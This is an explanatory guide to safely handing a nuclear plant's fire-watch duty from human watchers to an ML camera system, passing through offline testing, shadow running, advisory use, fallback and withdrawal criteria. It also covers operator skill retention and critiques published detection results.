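Automation can add work as well as remove it. Bainbridge cites an experiment by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer help, because the operator still made the decisions and also had to check the computer's. Analysts who read a whole ultrasonic record and then review every place the model has flagged would have the same problem.

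The busiest half hour matters more than the average shift, because complacency is most likely when other tasks compete for attention. Questionnaires can understate workload, as in the NRC's simulator research, so the team could also give the crew a routine second task, such as answering calls from the field, and see whether they answer more slowly when alerts arrive.

#### Retained skill

To learn whether people are losing skill, the licensee has to test them without the monitor, both before it goes into service and at intervals afterwards. A moderate loss is hard to detect. If crews caught 88% of planted faults before the change, a yearly test would need about 550 faults to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 82%. The licensee would have to spread these over many crews or several plants.

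The licensee needs to measure new recruits' performance separately. Bainbridge reported a concern in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. An average over the whole workforce could look acceptable for ten years while the experienced people retired. If recruits who have only worked with the monitor catch 70% of faults without it and the older operators catch 88%, the recruits' training is already inadequate, and the plant's human backup will get worse as the older operators leave.

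Regular practice can supply some of this data. For one week each month, field operators could make full rounds of a few pumps without seeing the monitor's output, while an engineer watched its alerts so that no real fault went unattended. The operators would keep their knowledge of how a healthy pump sounds, and any planted faults they found or missed would count towards the yearly test. The licensee would lose part of the labour saving, and should include that loss in the business case before anyone takes the operators off their rounds.

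## From running beside people to taking over: a fire watch worked through

A fire watch is a person whose only job is to watch one place for fire. The job is narrow and tedious, and researchers have already tried to automate it with cameras. This makes it a good example for tracing each stage of a handover from people to an ML monitor.

### What the watcher does

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.189 describes two uses of a fire watch at American nuclear plants. During hot work, such as welding or flame cutting, a qualified person should watch the work directly in case it starts a fire. Plants also post watchers when a fire protection system is out of service, for example when a room's smoke detectors are under repair.

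Al Rashdan, Griffel and Powell (2019) quote the guide's definition in *Automating Fire Watch in Industrial Environments through Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring*. Under that definition, as well as detecting fires, watchers should recognise activities and conditions that could start one, and know how to use an extinguisher and whom to notify. They report fires to the control room, which calls out the site's fire brigade, according to *Ad Hoc Fire Protection at Nuclear Plants Not Good Enough* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group.

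A plant may use the word "watch" for something different from what the guide describes. The guide isn't binding by itself, as petitioners for clearer rules pointed out to the NRC. The owner of the Waterford plant in Louisiana said it had "continuous" fire watches, but UCS reports that the NRC later found this meant someone passing by every 15 to 20 minutes. With a visit every 20 minutes, a fire would burn for ten minutes on average before anyone arrived.

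### Idaho's camera system

Al Rashdan, Griffel and Powell work at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government lab that wanted to help plants cut labour costs. They had no footage of fires in nuclear plants and couldn't film enough of their own, so they trained their software on data from 663 YouTube videos (1,000 according to the report's abstract) with labels such as "fire", "pump" and "turbine".

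The software first uses fixed colour rules to find reddish-yellow pixels, then cuts out any region with at least 300 of them. A standard image network reduces each cut-out to 1,024 numbers. A second neural network, which retains information from earlier frames, then classifies ten frames from ten seconds of video as fire or no fire.

The test used 62 other videos from the web, half of them with fires. The software missed no fires and raised false alarms on 8% of the videos without fires. The colour rules alone caught 61% of the fires and raised no false alarms. Finding 31 fires out of 31 supports a claim that the software misses no more than about 9% of fires. Even the 31 is uncertain, because some videos were probably left out of the count. No whole number of false alarms in 31 videos comes to 8% (two would be 6% and three would be 10%).

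These results also don't show how fast the software would report a fire. It labelled a video as fire if most of the video's ten-second windows looked like fire, and some videos lasted 15 minutes, which is too long for a live monitor to wait. When individual windows were judged, the software missed 5% of those with fire and raised false alarms on 15% of those without. A new window began every eight seconds, so a live system that sent an alert for each one could raise about 67 false alarms an hour.

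In *Detecting Fire with Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring for Nuclear Power Plant Environments*, Griffel, Al Rashdan and Boza (2021) trained a different network to classify single images. They collected 12,372 images and kept 2,474 for the test, half of which showed flames. The network classified 95.4% correctly, taking about 40 milliseconds for each. It missed 69 of the images with flames (5.6%) and raised false alarms on 45 of those without (3.6%). At one image a second, a 3.6% rate would be about 130 false alarms an hour, so a live version would have to flag several images before it sent an alert.

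The real error rates may be higher, because the test may have included close copies of training images. Griffel and colleagues split their images at random between training and testing, and some of the images came from a collection in which the 2019 team had found many near-identical scenes.

Neither system looks for smoke, which usually spreads faster than flames and can give an earlier warning. Another Idaho report, *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021), describes AI as usually faster and more accurate than humans. The fire tests can't confirm this, because no human watchers took part and none of the footage came from a nuclear plant. Griffel and colleagues recommend more testing.

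### Requests to replace the watcher

At least one American utility has asked to use remote cameras instead of continuous fire watches. The NRC found the request "not acceptable", according to the catalogue entry *Forwards safety evaluation re alternative compensatory measures for continuous fire watches* (NRC, 2024). The NRC released the record in 2024, but the decision may be much older. The entry gives no reasons for the decision. It also does not mention ML, so the utility may have proposed that a person watch a screen.

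A second entry, NRC's *Proposes to modify FP program re performance of compensatory fire watch activities* (2024), describes a proposal for an "electronic fire watch system" but not its outcome. Neither entry rules out a later approval. A licensee that wants to rely on a precedent should ask its regulator for one rather than assume that a camera counts as a fire watch.

### Defining the task

This invented example, including its figures, illustrates the order of the work. The smoke detectors in a pump room are obsolete and will take three years to replace, so the licensee posts a watcher there at all hours. The licensee wants a camera system to take over from the watcher.

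The licensee first sets a time limit for detecting a fire. A fire beside the oil pump could damage important cables within ten minutes. The control room needs one minute to call the fire brigade, and the brigade needs six to arrive and start work. That leaves three minutes for detection, so a later alert counts as a miss.

It then lists everything the watcher does. The American shipyard rule, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *1915.504 Fire watches* (2024), requires employers to put watchers' duties, training and equipment in writing. The rule doesn't apply to nuclear plants, but a document of the kind it requires is a useful starting point for the list.

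| Watcher's duty | Who or what would do it |
|---|---|
| **Detect a fire** | Camera system |
| **Notice hazards, such as oily rags** | Field operator on hourly visits |
| **Stop unsafe work** | Supervisor, with a posted watcher for all hot work |
| **Raise the alarm** | Automatic message to the control room |
| **Use an extinguisher** | Trained person stationed nearby |

The camera system takes over only the first duty and part of the fourth. A person still watches hot work, because sparks and flames are normal there and somebody has to be able to stop the job.

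The extinguisher may matter more than the speed of detection. A watcher who notices a fire 60 seconds after it starts can begin putting it out at 90 seconds. The camera system sends an alert at 20 seconds, but the brigade doesn't start work until 440 seconds. Fire engineers often assume that a growing fire's heat output rises with the square of time, so the brigade would face a fire about 24 times as strong as the one the watcher would face. Both responses meet the ten-minute limit, but the brigade's is clearly worse. A trained person who gets the alert directly and can start work two minutes later would face a fire about 2.4 times as strong as the watcher's.

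The licensee also lists the conditions in which the camera system can't do the job, such as failed lighting, steam, a dirty lens or scaffolding in front of the camera. ONR and the Environment Agency advise a separate hazard analysis for each way of using an AI system. Here that means one analysis for the camera system working beside the watcher and another for it working alone.

The project can move on when every duty and failure condition has a named person or piece of equipment to handle it. If nobody can reach the room with an extinguisher in time, the licensee should keep the watcher and use the cameras only as an extra check.

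### Measuring the watchers

The forty watchers in the trial each get ten planted events over six months. The events include flame-effect lamps, artificial smoke and pieces of cable heated inside a metal tray. The heated cable matters because people may smell a fire before they see it, and a trial with lamps alone would remove that advantage.

The team records each watcher's detection time and false reports, and whether the watcher was in the room. If watchers are often absent, as at Waterford, their detection rate will be low and easy for the camera system to match. In that case, the licensee should restore the required watch and restart the trial.

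The cameras record every event, but nobody runs the model yet. This keeps its alerts from influencing the watchers and provides a set of recordings that the developers haven't seen. The next stage can begin when the team has enough events for the comparison and has fixed the margin in writing. Here the margin is two percentage points, based on how often fires start and what else would stop them.

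### The offline test

An independent team runs the frozen model on all 400 recordings and compares its alerts with the watchers' reports.

| | Camera system detected | Camera system missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Watcher detected** | 366 | 10 |
| **Watcher missed** | 18 | 6 |

The watchers detected 376 events, or 94%, and the camera system detected 384, or 96%. The difference comes entirely from the 28 events that only one of them detected:

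(18 − 10) ÷ 400 = 0.02, or 2 points

The standard error, which measures how much this difference would vary by chance between repeated trials, is

√[18 + 10 − (18 − 10)² ÷ 400] ÷ 400 = 0.0132, or 1.3 points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −0.6 to +4.6 points. The camera system passes because it could plausibly be up to 0.6 points worse than the watchers, which is within the two-point margin. But the interval includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that the camera system is better. To meet Adelard's "probably better", the licensee would need another benefit, such as faster detection.

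The system may have passed partly by luck, since one exactly as good as the watchers would have had only about a one in three chance of passing with 400 events.

#### Ten misses in one corner

The team then looks up where the events took place. All ten events that only the watchers detected were in one corner, where a large pipe partly blocks the camera's view.

| | Events | Watchers detected | Camera system detected |
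|---|---|---|---|
| **Obscured corner** | 20 | 18 (90%) | 8 (40%) |
| **Rest of the room** | 380 | 358 (94%) | 376 (99%) |
| **Whole room** | 400 | 376 (94%) | 384 (96%) |

Chance is a poor explanation, because if watchers and cameras were equally good in the corner, all ten disagreements would favor the watchers in only about one in 1,000 trials.

The 96% depends on where the team placed the events. It put 5% of them in the corner, but the oil pump stands there, and half of all real fires might start beside it. If half did, the camera system would detect about 69% of fires and the watchers 92%. At the measured rates, the camera system detects more fires than the watchers only if fewer than about 9% of fires start in the corner.

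The interval is also less trustworthy than it looked, because the ten misses share a cause and so aren't independent.

More events spread over the whole room would not help, so the licensee has to change the arrangement. An infrared camera in the same position would also need a clear line of sight, according to the 2019 Idaho report. A portable smoke detector wouldn't, but it may respond late if the smoke drifts the other way. A second camera on the far side of the pipe is probably the best choice, perhaps with a heat detector above the pump.

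The team can check the new view without any ML by placing a small lamp at several heights in each square metre of the floor and confirming each time that it appears in at least one picture. This would take an afternoon. If the team had done this before the trial, it would have found the hidden corner without staging any fires.

The team should then set a separate pass mark for the corner and run new events there. If the system detects 29 out of 29, the licensee can be 95% confident that it detects at least 90% of events in the corner, which is about the rate the watchers achieved. The team should also repeat some events in the rest of the room, since the second camera could add false alarms. If the new arrangement still misses fires in the corner, the licensee keeps the watcher.

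### Shadow running

In shadow running, the licensee operates the new system beside the existing arrangement without acting on its output. The watcher stays in the pump room and doesn't see the new system's alerts. An observer elsewhere receives them and compares them with the watcher's reports. But if the observer sees what could be a real fire, they must raise the alarm at once, and the team removes that event from the comparison.

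The offline test used complete recordings, whereas a live system has to deal with dropped images, a busy network and changes in the room, such as an orange jacket hung on a valve or evening sun shining through a door. ONR and the Environment Agency suggest that some tests normally done at the factory may have to take place on site, because changes in lighting or temperature can affect an AI system.

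Real fires are so rare that the shadow period will probably include none, so the team plants 60 more events. If the system misses 4% of fires, as in the offline test, it should miss two or three of these. Eight or more misses would happen by chance less than once in 300 such trials, so that result would suggest a fault in the live system, such as heavy compression of the pictures.

The period also gives the first realistic false alarm rate. The licensee has set a limit of one a week. In 60 days the system raises three false alarms, or one every 20 days. From this, the licensee can be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than about one every eight days, which is just inside the limit. Seven false alarms in 60 days would also average fewer than one a week, but the licensee could not then be 95% confident that the true rate was within the limit.

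The shadow period should last until the room has been through its usual changes, including night lighting, cleaning and pump maintenance, even if the 60 days end first. The system can then start to advise if its detections, false alarms and outages have all stayed within their limits. A network problem may need only a repair and another shadow period. If the model itself misses fires it detected offline, it goes back to offline testing.

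### Advising the watcher

The alerts now go to the watcher and the control room, but the watcher keeps every duty. The licensee can no longer measure people and machine separately, because the watcher learns from each alert where to look. Instead, it measures how people use the system.

For some planted fires, the team lets the alert through and measures the time from the alert until someone stands at the fire with an extinguisher. If people respond in time to all 59 such alerts, the licensee can be 95% confident that they fail to respond in time to at most 5% of alerts. The person who will be stationed nearby has to take part, since the watcher won't be there after the change.

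For others, the team secretly blocks the alert and sees whether the watcher still notices. Watchers detected 94% of events before they had the system. If they now detect 75% without an alert, they have begun to rely on it, and the room no longer has two full checks. The licensee should then turn the alerts off and return to shadow running until the watchers' detection recovers, because otherwise it would be replacing them without having decided to.

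Participants in the sandbox run by ONR and the Environment Agency wanted users to distrust the AI at first and to challenge its output. They also expected that operators might eventually have to justify overruling it. On a fire watch, anyone who dismisses an alert should record why, but anyone should be free to raise the alarm without an alert and without giving a reason.

### Replacement with a fallback

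The watcher can leave the room once the system has passed its test in advisory use, people have shown they can do the watcher's other duties, and the licensee has any approval it needs. The licensee should describe the new arrangement as a camera system with hourly visits, because calling it a "continuous fire watch" would repeat Waterford's mistake.

Replacement should begin with this one room. ONR and the Environment Agency advise users moving an AI system to a new operation to assume that existing training data are inadequate unless they can show otherwise. A second pump room may have different lighting, pipes and fire hazards, so it needs its own lamp check, planted events and shadow period. It may not need another 400 events if the two rooms are very similar.

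When the camera system fails, the control room sends the person stationed nearby to stand in the room, and a trained replacement takes over within 30 minutes. This works only if the failure is obvious. A design criterion in NRC's *RG 1.189, Revision 4* requires a reactor's protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state if it loses power or is exposed to conditions such as fire. The criterion doesn't cover fire watches, but the principle makes sense for them too. A fire may have destroyed a camera that stops sending pictures, so the control room should treat a lost picture as a possible fire until someone has checked the room.

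The number of watchers needed on call depends on how many rooms can lose their cameras together. If the licensee later puts eight rooms on one server, a single failure would require eight watchers at once. A plant with only two on call would need separate servers, more watchers or a way to make the other six rooms safe, such as shutting down their oil pumps.

The plant should practise the fallback without warning, including on night shifts. If replacements repeatedly arrive late, the system goes back to an advisory role, even if it has detected every planted fire, because the safety case also relied on the replacements arriving on time.

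### When to withdraw the system

The licensee should write down the conditions for withdrawing the automated system before the human watcher leaves, because managers will find it easier to explain away a bad result once the plant depends on the savings.

| What happens | What the licensee does |
|---|---|
| **The lights, a camera or the network fails** | Posts a watcher until the system is working and a test alert gets through |
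| **Someone moves a camera or blocks its view** | Posts a watcher until the lamp check shows full coverage |
| **The supplier changes the model** | Keeps the old version, or posts a watcher until the new one has passed its retest |
| **False alarms exceed one a week for two months** | Returns the system to an advisory role |
| **The system misses a real fire within its stated range** | Withdraws it and investigates |
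| **The system misses two or more of a month's ten planted fires** | Withdraws it and returns to offline testing |

The last condition will sometimes remove a healthy system. A system that still misses 4% of fires has about a 6% chance each month of missing two or more out of ten, so it would fail about once every 17 months. A system whose miss rate had risen to 20% would have a 62% chance of failing in any one month and an 86% chance of failing within two. A limit of three misses would almost never remove the healthy system, but it would catch the worse one in only about a third of months. The limit of two is better here because a mistaken withdrawal costs only a few weeks of watchers' wages.

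The supplier contract has to support these conditions. ONR warns that disputes over intellectual property may arise when a licensee asks for evidence about a supplier's model. It also says that a licensee needs secure, traceable procedures for updates. If the supplier can change the model remotely without notice, the licensee can't know whether it is still using the version it tested.

The shift manager should be able to withdraw the system at once, without asking the people who bought it. More than one person should have to approve putting it back into service. The team first finds out why the system failed, then returns to the earliest stage affected. A broken cable may need only a repair and a test alert, but if the system missed an oil fire, the team needs new events and another offline test.

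The plant can withdraw the automated watch only while it still has people who can do the job. ONR expects safety cases to consider how reliance on AI affects staff skills, especially where people must step in when the AI is unavailable. The number of trained watchers should therefore have its own minimum. If retirements bring the number below that minimum, the licensee has to train more watchers or end the automated watch while it still has enough people to take over.
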